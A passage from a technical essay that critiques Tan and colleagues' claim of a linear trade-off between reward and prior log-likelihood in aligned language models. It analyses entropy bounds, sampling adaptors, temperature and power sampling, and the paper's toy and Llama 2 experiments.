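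$$p(a^t) = \frac{1}{\log_2(t+1)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(t+2)}$$

The probabilities sum to 1 because neighboring terms cancel. The model generates "a" 37% of the time and "aa" 13% of the time, but 5% of its strings are longer than a million letters. The contribution of length *t* to the entropy shrinks only about as fast as 1/(*t* log *t*), and the sum of such terms is infinite. The average information content of a growing corpus therefore never converges.

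Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, can't behave this way. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) proves that a Transformer's probability of ending the string never falls below some positive number *c*, however long the text so far. The vectors that enter the first layer lie in a bounded region. Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of vectors, and an average can't lie farther from the origin than the farthest vector in it. The other operations in a layer are continuous functions of one vector at a time, so they also keep the vectors in a bounded region. After a fixed number of layers, the output vectors therefore lie in a closed, bounded region that doesn't depend on the length of the text. The softmax function, which turns an output vector into next-token probabilities, gives the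 end-of-string token a positive probability everywhere in that region. Because this probability is a continuous function of the output vector, it has a positive minimum on the region, which can serve as *c*.

The uniform lower bound matters because a string may never end if the probability of stopping shrinks too fast, even if it is always positive. Du and colleagues also construct a small recurrent network that ends the string at step *t* with probability 1/(eᵗ + 1). Its finite strings have a total probability of only about 0.70, so with probability of about 0.30 it never stops.

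Given the lower bound *c*, the probability that a text goes on for *n* tokens without ending is at most (1 − *c*)ⁿ, so its average length is at most 1/*c* tokens. Each token adds at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size to the entropy on average, so the entropy is finite.

The proof by Tan and colleagues takes a different route and contains a gap. They claim that the sum of *p*(*y*)^γ over all strings is finite for every γ between 0 and 1, but they leave out the number of strings of each length. A model that stops with probability 0.1 at each step, and otherwise writes one of two letters with equal probability, is a counterexample. With γ = 1/2, the contribution from strings of length *n* is proportional to 1.34ⁿ, so the sum is infinite. The conclusion still holds, because the sum converges when γ is close enough to 1 (above 0.87 in this example). For such a γ, the sum equals the average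 of exp((1 − γ)*I*), and since this average is finite, so are the mean and variance of *I*.

Du and colleagues' argument relies on softmax probabilities being strictly positive, but a sampling rule such as top-*k* can remove the end-of-string token from the candidates. They describe a model that is certain to stop under ordinary sampling but runs forever when it always picks the most probable token. In practice, developers cap output length. This leaves a finite number of possible strings, so the entropy and variance are finite, though they may be large.

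### An exponential version of the bound

Tan and colleagues also prove a version in which the probability of a miss falls exponentially with the number of strings:

$$P\left( \left| H(q) + \overline{\log q} \right| \ge \varepsilon \right) \le 2\, e^{-s(\varepsilon) N}$$

The proof uses the Chernoff method, which applies a Chebyshev-style argument to the exponential of the sum instead of its square. For independent strings, the average of this exponential is the product of *N* equal factors, each the average of exp(*tI*) for some small positive *t*. That average is finite for a Transformer by the argument above. If *t* is small enough, the product, after allowing for the margin, shrinks with every additional string.

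The rate *s* depends on the margin and the model. Tan and colleagues say they have no universal constant and leave finding one to future work. If information content were normally distributed, the rate would be ε²/(2*V*(*I*)), or 1/800 in the example with a variance of 400 and a margin of 1. The bound for 2,000 strings would then be 0.16, hardly better than Chebyshev's 0.2, but for 200,000 strings it would be around 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

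The guarantee can be much weaker if we know only the lower bound on the model's stopping probability. With *c* = 0.001 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that bound guarantees a finite average only for *t* below about 0.0001, so the guaranteed rate at a margin of 1 is also below 0.0001. For 2,000 strings, the resulting bound on the probability is greater than 1, which makes it useless.

### Why a trade-off doesn't follow

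Tan and colleagues conclude from Proposition 1 that average reward and average log-likelihood "will trade off linearly." Their paper appeared in November 2024 at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, and no one appears to have published a criticism of this step or a reply to it. The objections below rest on elementary derivations that readers can check.

For a fixed model and sampling setting, average prior log-likelihood and average reward both approach their expected values as the corpus size *N* grows. On a chart with one average on each axis and a dot for each corpus, the dots converge to a single point. Lines of any slope can pass through that point, so it doesn't establish whether reward falls or rises with likelihood.

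If reward and prior log-likelihood have finite variances, the variance of any fixed combination of their averages is proportional to 1/*N*, and Chebyshev's inequality bounds it in the same way. This includes average log-likelihood *minus* average reward over β. If concentration were enough to prove a trade-off, the concentration of this difference would also prove that the two averages rise together.

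Suppose, for example, that β = 0.1. Across single strings from the aligned model, prior log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 16 nats, reward has a standard deviation of 0.8, and their correlation is +0.3125. The standard deviation of *r*/β is then 8, and the variance of information content is

$$16^2 + 8^2 + 2 \times 0.3125 \times 16 \times 8 = 400$$

This is the variance from the earlier example, so at most 0.2% of corpora of 200,000 strings fall outside the band of Proposition 1, which extends one nat on each side. For the combination with the minus sign, the last term is subtracted, so the variance is only 240 and the bound tightens to 0.12%. Average log-likelihood varies between such corpora with a standard deviation of just 0.036 nats, and nearly all of them fall inside the band whichever way it slopes.

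For independent draws, the slope of the cloud comes from the single strings. The covariance of the two averages is the covariance for single strings divided by *N*, and both variances are also divided by *N*. These factors cancel in the correlation:

$$\mathrm{Corr}\big(\overline{\log p},\, \bar r\big) = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\log p,\, r\big)$$

In the example, the correlation between a corpus's average likelihood and its average reward is +0.3125 at every corpus size. If the correlation across corpora has the opposite sign to the correlation across strings, as in the experiments of Tan and colleagues, the cause must be how the corpora were pooled or selected.

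In a more extreme case, from the four-string example in the previous section, the rewards that favor common strings equal log₂ *p* + 3. The tilted distribution satisfies every assumption of Proposition 1, yet average reward equals average log-likelihood plus 3 in every corpus, so the correlation is +1.

One can determine the sign of the correlation without a reward model. At the optimum, *r*/β equals log *q* − log *p* plus a constant, so

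$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(\log p, \frac{r}{\beta}\right) = \mathrm{Cov}(\log p, \log q) - \mathrm{Var}(\log p)$$

Given a sample from the aligned model, we can fit a straight line that predicts each string's log-probability under the aligned model from its log-probability under the prior. If the slope is below 1, reward and prior log-likelihood are negatively correlated in that sample, both for single strings and for independent corpora. If the slope is above 1, they are positively correlated. The slope is 2 for the rewards that favor common strings and 296/256, or about 1.16, in the numerical example.

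### Corpora with equal probability under the aligned model

An exact trade-off does exist among corpora that are equally probable under the aligned model. If their average log-probability under *q* is *L*, then

$$\bar r = \beta\,(L + \log Z) - \beta\, \overline{\log p}$$

Within this group, average reward falls by β for each additional nat of average prior log-likelihood. The relationship holds for corpora of any size, including a single string. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the aligned model gives two answers to a prompt the same probability, but one of them is 10 nats less likely under the prior. That answer's reward must be exactly 1 point higher, because only a higher reward could offset its lower prior probability.

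This part of Tan and colleagues' reading is sound, but equipartition does not make it true of all large corpora. Nearly all large corpora have roughly the same average log-probability under *q*, but the remaining differences shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*, and so do the differences in average reward and average prior log-likelihood. Variation in log *q* can therefore hide or reverse the slope of −β in an ordinary sample of corpora, however large the corpora are. To observe the slope reliably, one has to select corpora whose average log *q* agrees much more closely than it would by chance, or construct corpora that cover an unusually wide range of prior log-likelihood. The paper's toy experiment takes the second approach, then fits a line to the corpora in the typical set.

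The linear reading is also approximately right without any selection if information content varies much less than prior log-likelihood, because reward over β must then nearly cancel the variation in log *p*. The limiting case is the four-string example with rewards that favor rare strings. Its tilted distribution is uniform, so information content has zero variance and every corpus lies exactly on the line. A real aligned model would come close to this if it gave similar probabilities to all the strings it generates while the prior's probabilities for them varied widely. Differences in length make this less likely, because longer strings tend to have lower total log-probability under both models.

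### Implicit rewards and imperfect training

Tan and colleagues can drop the assumption of exact optimality by using the implicit reward, but this removes the prior from the result. When one substitutes log *q* − log *p* + log *Z* for *r*/β in the expression for Proposition 1, the log *p* terms cancel and so do the log *Z* terms:

$$C + \overline{\log p} + \frac{\bar r}{\beta} = H(q) + \overline{\log q}$$

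Only the equipartition property of *q* remains. The proposition therefore holds for any two models that give positive probability to the same strings, provided that *q* has finite entropy and variance. It would hold even if *q* were trained on court judgments and *p* on recipes, with no preference data for either. So when the reward is implicit, the proposition can't provide evidence about what alignment does.

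With an explicit reward model, the proposition does have content beyond equipartition, and that content comes from the assumption that training reached the tilted distribution. Let *q\** be that distribution, which Tan and colleagues write as *p*₊, and let *q* be the model that training actually produced. The identity for single strings now involves log *q\** instead of log *q*. Averaging it over text from *q* gives

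$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] + \frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r]}{\beta} = \log Z - H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The corpus averages still concentrate if log *q\** has finite variance over text from *q*, but the constant in the proposition becomes *H*(*q*) + KL(*q*‖*q\**) − log *Z*. Since log *Z* is usually unknown, we can't infer the size of the KL term from the sum, even when the sum is well concentrated.

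The four-string example shows how much the sum can vary between models. With the rewards that favor common strings, log₂ *Z* is 1.46. At the optimum, the entropy is 1.19 bits and the divergence is zero, so the sum is 0.27. If training left the model identical to the prior, the entropy would be 1.75 bits and the divergence from the optimum would be 0.21 bits, so the sum would be −0.50. In large corpora, the sum would concentrate tightly around a different constant for each model.

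Some methods, such as best-of-*n* sampling, come close to the optimum without training. In best-of-*n* sampling, the user samples *n* answers from the prior and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that for long strings the resulting distribution is close to the optimum of KL-constrained training, if tokens are independent and *n* grows exponentially with length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to Markov sequences, in which each token can depend on recent ones.

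A trade-off in the usual sense compares different distributions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a curve of the highest average reward attainable at each level of KL divergence from the prior, without assumptions about the structure of the language model or the reward. Each point on that curve is a different model. Proposition 1 describes strings from a single distribution, and its constant contains that distribution's entropy. Raising the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens changes the distribution, which changes both its entropy and its divergence from *q\**. The proposition therefore can't be used to predict how much reward a change of sampling setting gains or loses for each nat of prior log-likelihood.

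## How temperature and truncation move reward and likelihood

We can also use the earlier covariance argument for β to predict how changing the temperature moves average reward and average prior log-likelihood. But the argument covers temperature applied to whole strings, while ordinary sampling applies it one token at a time, and the two can move likelihood in opposite directions.

### Scaling and truncation

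*On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) gives sampling adaptors a common framework and describes their effect as a trade-off in which the model can no longer produce some strings, but more of what it does produce is good. Tan and colleagues split each adaptor into two steps. The scaling step raises every probability to a power. The truncation step sets some probabilities to zero, and the tokens it removes can depend on the text so far, as in the general definition in *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022). In the table, *H* is the entropy of the next-token distribution.

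| Rule | Scaling | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature τ | Power of 1/τ | All |
| Top-*k* | None | The *k* most probable |
| Nucleus (top-*p*) | None | The smallest set with total probability of at least π |
| η-sampling | None | Those with probability above min(ε, √ε·e^(−*H*)) |
| Locally typical | None | Those with surprisal closest to *H*, until their total probability reaches π |

Suppose five tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Top-2 sampling keeps the first two and rescales them to 0.67 and 0.33. Nucleus sampling with π = 0.85 keeps the first three. The entropy is 1.27 nats. Locally typical sampling with π = 0.2 keeps only the second token, whose surprisal of 1.39 nats is closest to the entropy, and drops the most probable one. η-sampling with ε = 0.0009 keeps all five. Its threshold stays at 0.0009 until the entropy exceeds 3.5 nats and then falls, which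 lets the method keep more tokens when entropy is high.

The order of temperature scaling and truncation affects which tokens are kept. At τ = 2, the most probable token falls from 0.50 to 0.35, and a nucleus computed after this scaling needs four tokens instead of three. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, point out that raising the temperature under nucleus sampling therefore both spreads probability among plausible tokens and lets in implausible ones. Their alternative cuts the list at the steepest relative drop in the model's raw scores, whose position does not depend on temperature. In the formula of Tan and colleagues, the unscaled probabilities also determine which tokens are kept.

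### Normalizing each token or the whole string

After scaling and truncation, the weights no longer sum to one. Write γ for the adjusted weight of a token. Ordinary samplers divide by the total at every step, which gives a string the probability

$$\ddot q(y) = \prod_t \frac{\gamma(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v \gamma(v \mid y_{<t})$$

The alternative is to multiply the raw weights and divide only once, by their total over all strings:

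$$\tilde q(y) = \frac{\prod_t \gamma(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Z_\gamma}$$

Tan and colleagues call the first kind locally normalized and the second globally normalized. Their theory uses the second because normalizing at each token can change how strings rank.

The example uses three letters, *a*, *b* and *c*, and an end token. The first letter is *a* or *b*, each with probability 0.5. After *a*, the probabilities are 0.4 for *a*, 0.4 for the end token, 0.1 for *b* and 0.1 for *c*. After *b*, they are 0.4 for *b*, 0.3 for the end token, 0.2 for *c* and 0.1 for *a*. Top-2 sampling therefore allows only two options after the first letter, which are repeating that letter or ending the text.

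| String | Original model | Top-2, per token | Top-2, whole string |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0.032 | 0.0625 | 0.055 |
| bbb | 0.024 | 0.070 | 0.041 |

Per-token normalization reverses the ranks of "aaa" and "bbb". The surviving tokens have a total probability of 0.8 after *a* but only 0.7 after *b*, and dividing by the smaller number three times raises "bbb" more than "aaa". A string therefore gains more probability at positions where the adaptor removed more. Whole-string normalization keeps the original 4 to 3 ratio of "aaa" to "bbb".

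Over a long text these divisions add up. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) prove in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* that for some models the KL divergence between the two versions grows in proportion to the maximum length *T*. For nucleus sampling it can't exceed *T* log(1/π), or about 54 nats for 512 tokens and π = 0.9.

Whole-string normalization is easier to analyze, but it doesn't usually give better text. Gareev and colleagues compared it with per-token normalization on four Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using eight settings each of top-*k* and nucleus sampling. In most settings, the whole-string version scored worse on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing. Per-token normalization gave longer and less repetitive text. The formulas may explain this difference. Relative to the per-token version, the whole-string version weights each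 string by its product of *Z*ₜ. Under truncation, that product is largest for short strings and for strings along which the model stays confident, including repetitive ones.

### Low temperature and the power distribution

For temperature, whole-string normalization gives the power distribution, in which a string's probability is proportional to *p*(*y*)^α with α = 1/τ. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use it to draw better answers from models without further training, and prove that ordinary low-temperature sampling doesn't produce it. Their proof compares the weight that each method gives to a next token *x*, where *c* runs over everything that could follow:

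$$\text{power: } \sum_c p(xc)^\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{low temperature: } \Big(\sum_c p(xc)\Big)^\alpha$$

The first is a sum of powers, and the second is a power of a sum. They are equal when only one continuation is possible but differ in general.

Their example has four two-letter strings, with probabilities of 0 for "aa", 0.40 for "ab", and 0.25 each for "ba" and "bb". These sum to 0.9, a slip that doesn't affect the comparison. At α = 2, the power distribution gives *a* a weight of 0.40² = 0.16 as the first letter and *b* a weight of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, so it prefers *a*. Low-temperature sampling gives them 0.40² = 0.16 and 0.50² = 0.25, so it prefers *b*. After rescaling the original probabilities to sum to one, the full distributions are:

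| String | Original model | Temperature 0.5 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.444 | 0.390 | 0.561 |
| ba | 0.278 | 0.305 | 0.219 |
| bb | 0.278 | 0.305 | 0.219 |
| Average log-likelihood (nats) | −1.07 | −1.10 | −1.02 |

Lowering the temperature made the most probable string less probable and reduced average log-likelihood. It favored the likelier letter at each step, but after the likelier first letter, the model is evenly split on the next one. Sampling from the power distribution can't have these effects. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu et al., 2026) shows that the power distribution is the unique maximizer of α times average log-likelihood plus entropy, so no other distribution with the same entropy has a higher average log-likelihood.

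The power distribution can strongly favor tokens that concentrate probability on a few completions. Karan and Du compare a token that leads to one certain completion with a token whose probability is spread evenly over *N* completions. The power distribution favors the first token unless the second is more than *N*^(1−1/α) times as probable. At α = 4 and *N* = 16, the threshold is eight. By contrast, low-temperature sampling always favors the token that is more probable at the current step.

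Later papers express the difference in a form that a sampler can use. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) writes the power distribution's next-token rule as the low-temperature rule times a correction for possible continuations. The correction is the sum of *p*(*c* | *x*)^α over all continuations, and it disappears at the last token. In the example, it is 1 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same correction using Rényi entropy, which generalizes ordinary entropy. The correction is larger when probability is concentrated on fewer continuations. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the power and low-temperature distributions match if and only if the product of the per-step totals *Z*ₜ is the same for every string.

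### From per-token samples to whole-string samples

Nobody can sum over all strings to find *Z*γ, but the independent Metropolis–Hastings algorithm doesn't need it. The algorithm draws complete strings from an ordinary per-token sampler and repeats some of them so that their frequencies approach those of the whole-string version. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a string *y* with the per-token sampler.
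2. Draw a candidate *y′* in the same way, without reference to *y*.
3. Compute the ratio $a = \dfrac{\tilde q(y')\,\ddot q(y)}{\tilde q(y)\,\ddot q(y')}$, in which *Z*γ cancels.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below *a*, record *y′* and make it the current string. Otherwise record *y* again.
5. Return to step 2.

The ratio simplifies to *w*(*y′*)/*w*(*y*), where *w* is the product of a string's per-step totals *Z*ₜ. In the top-2 example, *w* is 0.8³ = 0.512 for "aaa" and 0.7³ = 0.343 for "bbb". The chain always accepts a move from "bbb" to "aaa" but accepts the reverse move only 67% of the time. This difference undoes the advantage that per-token division gave to "bbb".

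Neighboring entries in a chain are often identical, so they aren't independent draws. For each setting, Gareev and colleagues ran 200 separate chains of 500 steps and kept only the last string from each. Tan and colleagues kept every entry from much longer chains that moved through a fixed pool of generated texts. Because that pool contained answers to 1,000 prompts, the chains could also change how often each prompt appeared.

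Tan and colleagues found that the chain accepted over 95% of candidates for every adaptor, and concluded that per-token samplers are good approximations of the whole-string versions. Such a high rate requires *w* to be almost constant across strings. If log *w* were normally distributed, its standard deviation could be at most about 0.09 nats. So small a spread is plausible for mild truncation but surprising for temperature. At τ = 0.5, *Z*ₜ is 1 where the model is certain and 0.5 where it is split evenly between two tokens, so a single such split changes log *w* by 0.69. Perhaps the correction covered only truncation and left the temperature step normalized per token.

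Log-likelihoods have differed much more in attempts to sample the power distribution. Karan and Du's sampler extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens instead of proposing whole answers from scratch. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything from there and applies an accept-or-reject test. With ten such steps per block, it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) reports that the log-likelihoods compared in the test still differ by tens of nats. At high α, the sampler therefore accepts nearly every increase in likelihood and rejects nearly every decrease, so the chain reaches a likely answer and stays there. A different sampler, which extends 64 partial answers in parallel, ended with only six distinct prefixes.

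Gains from such samplers are therefore weak evidence about the power distribution itself. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) also distinguishes the ideal distribution from the error of a sampler with finitely many candidates. To test the power distribution directly, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models toward it, using the prior's log-likelihood as the reward. The fine-tuned models came much closer to it than the samplers had, but they were more accurate than low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks.

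### When an adaptor acts on the prior

Tan and colleagues argue that a whole-string adaptor on the aligned model has the same effect as that adaptor on the prior, followed by the reward tilt. If this is so, a user can choose an adaptor for its effect on prior likelihood and let the trade-off set the reward. The argument starts from *q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β). Truncation with whole-string normalization multiplies this by a factor *F*(*y*), which is 1 if every token of the string survives and 0 otherwise:

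$$\tilde q(y) \propto F(y)\, p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If *F* depends only on the prior, then *F*(*y*)*p*(*y*) is just the truncated prior, and the claim follows.

This requires that alignment not change which tokens survive truncation after any prefix, and that the adaptor not scale probabilities. Tan and colleagues state both assumptions.

The first assumption is hard to satisfy when alignment changes which tokens are most probable. With *k* = 1, it would require the aligned model and the prior to always produce the same text. If each string in the earlier four-string example with rewards (0, 1, 2, 2) is a single token and β is 1/2, the tilted probabilities are proportional to 0.5, 1, 2 and 2. Top-2 sampling then keeps C and D from the aligned model but would keep A and B from the prior. In the aligned model, it raises average reward from 1.64 to 2 and lowers average log₂ *p* from −2.64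 to −3, although Tan and colleagues expect top-*k* sampling to do the reverse.

Even if the sets match, truncation doesn't have to trade reward against likelihood. Whole-string truncation conditions the aligned model on the surviving strings, so average reward falls only if they have below-average reward. If the adaptor removes mainly incoherent text, reward and likelihood can both rise.

The second assumption excludes temperature, although the paper uses high temperature as its example of lowering likelihood and raising reward. Raising the aligned distribution to the power 1/τ gives *p*(*y*)^(1/τ) exp(*r*(*y*)/(βτ)). A temperature above 1 therefore flattens the prior and weakens the reward tilt, as if β had grown to βτ. Whether average reward rises depends on which of these effects is larger.

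### The temperature rule

Let *s* = 1/τ, so that heating lowers *s*. With whole-string normalization, the aligned model at temperature τ is

$$q_s(y) \propto \exp\Big( s \Big[ \log p(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} \Big] \Big)$$

This has the same form as the reward tilt, with the bracket in place of the reward and *s* in place of 1/β. The derivative of any average with respect to *s* is therefore its covariance with the bracket:

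$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{ds} = \mathrm{Cov}(r, \log p) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\beta}$$

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\log p]}{ds} = \mathrm{Var}(\log p) + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, \log p)}{\beta}$$

All variances and covariances are those of strings sampled at the current temperature. Heating buys reward with likelihood when the first derivative is negative and the second is positive, which requires

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{Var}(\log p) < \mathrm{Cov}(r, \log p) < -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\beta}$$

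Let ρ be the correlation between reward and prior log-likelihood, and *m* the standard deviation of *r*/β divided by that of log *p*. Since a correlation can't be below −1, the condition reduces to ρ < −*m*. The correlation must be negative enough to outweigh the reward lost to the weaker tilt, which is impossible if *m* is 1 or more.

If ρ is above both −*m* and −1/*m*, which includes every positive correlation, heating lowers both reward and likelihood. If ρ is below −1/*m*, heating raises likelihood and lowers reward. Heating can never raise both, because the derivative of their combination in the bracket equals its variance, which is never negative.

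In the numerical example from the previous section, *m* is 0.5, so raising the temperature would increase average reward only if the correlation were below −0.5. With the actual correlation of +0.3125, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.01 lowers average reward by about 0.1 and average log-likelihood by about 3 nats.

The four strings can produce all three outcomes. The table again uses base-2 logarithms and compares ordinary sampling with the limit of infinite temperature, where every string is equally likely.

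| Rewards for A, B, C, D | β | Average log₂ *p*, τ = 1 → ∞ | Average reward, τ = 1 → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | −2.00 → −2.25 | 1.00 → 1.25 |
| 0, 1, 2, 2 | 1/2 | −2.64 → −2.25 | 1.64 → 1.25 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1.36 → −2.25 | 1.64 → 0.75 |

Only the first row shows the trade-off that Tan and colleagues describe. In the second row, the strong tilt has already made the rare, high-reward strings the most probable, so raising the temperature moves probability back toward common strings.

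In the first row, lowering the temperature to τ = 0.5 happens to recover the prior exactly, with an average log-likelihood of −1.75 and an average reward of 0.75. The three points for τ = 0.5, 1 and ∞ lie on a line with a slope of −1. If Proposition 1 described the trade-off between sampling settings, the slope would be −β, or −2.

This mismatch isn't peculiar to the example. Adding β times the second derivative to the first gives

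$$\frac{d}{ds}\Big( \mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\log p] \Big) = \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\Big( \log p + \frac{r}{\beta} \Big)$$

Heating therefore always lowers the sum that Proposition 1 treats as constant for a single distribution. When heating raises reward, the reward rises by less than β for each nat of log-likelihood lost. The slope could equal −β only if the variance were zero, but then all strings would be equally probable under the aligned model and temperature would have no effect.

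### What changes with per-token temperature

A similar rule holds for ordinary temperature sampling. The per-step totals *Z*ₜ also change with *s*, and taking them into account gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{ds} = \mathrm{Cov}(f, D), \qquad D(y) = \sum_t \Big( \log q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \mathbb{E}_t[\log q] \Big)$$

Here *f* is reward or prior log-likelihood, and 𝔼ₜ is the average over possible next tokens at that position and temperature. Lowering the whole-string temperature favors strings that are more probable than the average string, whereas lowering the per-token temperature favors strings whose tokens are more probable than the alternatives at their positions. In Karan and Du's example, *b* is the more likely first letter and so has a positive *D*, even though both strings that begin with it are less probable than "ab".

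Per-token and whole-string heating can differ even more when text length varies. Take the model from the previous section that stops with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise writes one of two letters with equal probability. Per-token heating to τ = 1.5 raises the stopping probability to 0.155, because the end token is the least likely option. The average text shrinks from 9 letters to about 5.5, and its total log-likelihood under the original model rises from −9.5 to −6.7 nats. Whole-string heating to the same temperature is impossible, because there are so many long strings that their flattened weights have an infinite sum at any temperature above about 1.15. A cap on length would make the sum finite, but most of the probability would go to strings near the cap.

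The inequalities for whole-string temperature are therefore a useful guide to real samplers, but they may not always hold. Applying the exact per-token version requires the aligned model's full next-token distribution at each position, which anyone running an open model can record while sampling.

### Measured effects of temperature

In a Llama 2 model, Tan and colleagues found that hotter sampling gave higher average reward. Recent measurements on tasks with checkable answers mostly show the opposite. Karan and Du found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% of MATH500 problems with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. Ding and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models on four reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy fell as temperature rose under top-*k*, nucleus and min-*p* sampling (which keeps tokens above a fraction of the top token's probability), and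 was close to zero at a temperature of 10. It didn't collapse under the sampling rule they proposed, whose set of candidate tokens doesn't grow with temperature.

A few token positions may account for much of the damage from sampling at high temperature. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) studied 100 correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written by always choosing the most probable token. Where that token was a whole number, they measured how often replacing it with a sampled token led to a wrong final answer. Some positions were far riskier than others, and the risk correlated with the model's entropy at that position. In one problem, writing 30 instead of 20 as the price of the cleats changed the final answer from 115 to 105. A sampler that switched to the most probable token at risky positions kept more of its accuracy at high temperatures.

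*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified model in which only a few tokens are acceptable at each step. Raising the temperature always lowers the share of acceptable text, but coverage of the acceptable texts, a measure of variety, often rises at first and then falls as unacceptable tokens come to dominate. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for a Qwen3-4B model trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 competition problems, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was right was 58.25% at τ = 0.4, 61.40% at 0.6 and 59.10% at 0.8. The best temperature for a user who can check many attempts may therefore be higher than the best temperature for a single answer.

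The direction of temperature's effect on reward varies more for helpfulness and style than for mathematics problems, where a single wrong token can ruin a correct answer. Karan and Du also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model judges answers to general requests. A low temperature raised the score of Phi-3.5-mini-instruct from 14.8 to 18.2 but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B from 7.1 to 5.3. *MATO* (2026), which adapts answers to a user's preferences during generation, measured reward directly. Average reward fell steadily but modestly, from 0.331 at temperature 0 to 0.298 at temperature 1.

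The effect of temperature may also depend on the training method. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) compared summaries from several preference-trained models at different temperatures. As the temperature fell, the win rate rose for the model trained with DPO and dropped for the one trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. The paper suggests that PPO did worse because its training samples were drawn at a temperature of 1. The win rates are measured against other models, so part of each change could come from the opponents. If the paper's explanation is right, the effect of temperature on reward depends on the temperature used to sample text during training, which the formula for the ideal tilted distribution leaves out.

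## Experiments within one aligned model, and why the correlation reverses

Tan and colleagues looked for the trade-off in a toy model with 1,000 strings, a Llama 2 model trained with RLHF, and a Mistral model trained with DPO. For each model, they measured the correlation between reward and prior log-likelihood across individual strings and across the averages of large corpora.

| Experiment | Reward | Across strings | Across corpora |
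|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | log *q* − log *p* | +0.43 | −0.92 (typical corpora only) |
| Llama 2 7B, RLHF | Learned reward model | +0.38 | −0.93 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | Implicit reward | Positive, no figure given | −0.97 |

The figures for strings are rank correlations, and those for corpora are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely points follow a straight line. Tan and colleagues attribute the change of sign to typicality, but a simpler explanation is enough for the two real language models. Averaging over many strings removes the differences between strings and leaves those between sampling settings.

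### The toy experiment

Tan and colleagues drew the toy aligned model from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities. They set its parameter to 0.1, which gives most of the 1,000 strings very little probability. The entropy is about 5 nats, the same as for about 150 equally likely strings. To build the prior, they distorted these probabilities, added noise, and rescaled the result. They defined the reward as log *q* − log *p*, which is the implicit reward with β = 1. Then they tuned the distortion and the noise until reward and prior log-likelihood correlated positively across strings.

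Ordinary corpora of 100,000 strings from this model would all have nearly the same averages, so their points on a chart would cluster together instead of forming a line. To get a wider range, Tan and colleagues used a weighted resampling method called causal bootstrapping to produce 1,000 corpora spread evenly over ten bands of average prior log-likelihood. They found the correlation of −0.92 among the corpora in the typical set.

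That result follows almost entirely from the design. As shown earlier, typical corpora are about equally probable under the aligned model, so average reward among them has to fall by about β (here 1) for each extra nat of prior log-likelihood. The ten bands spread the corpora widely enough in log-likelihood to make this trade-off visible. If Tan and colleagues had sampled the corpora in the ordinary way, the correlation across corpora would have matched the correlation across the strings they drew.

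They also report that the median typical corpus was 10⁸⁴ times as probable as the median atypical one, with log-probabilities of −500,523 and −500,718. That is a gap of 195 nats over 100,000 strings, or 0.002 nats per string. For a distribution of this kind, the information content of a string has a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats, so the total for 100,000 strings varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 375 nats. Two ordinary corpora can easily differ by a factor larger than 10⁸⁴, so the reported ratio is poor evidence that corpora off the line are rare.

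### Llama 2 with a learned reward model

The main experiment used three 7-billion-parameter models based on Llama 2: a prior, a reward model and an RLHF-tuned model. Rando and Tramèr had trained them for a study of poisoned human feedback, and Tan and colleagues used the baseline versions. For each sampling setting, they generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a helpfulness dataset, giving 2,000 texts. They computed each text's total log-likelihood under the prior and scored it with the reward model used in the RLHF training.

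Each setting combined a truncation rule with a temperature of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5. The paper reports five rules and 25 settings but lists six rules: top-*k* with *k* = 30 and 50, nucleus sampling with π = 0.90 and 0.95, η-sampling and locally typical sampling. Six rules at five temperatures would make 30 settings. Unmodified sampling was a baseline.

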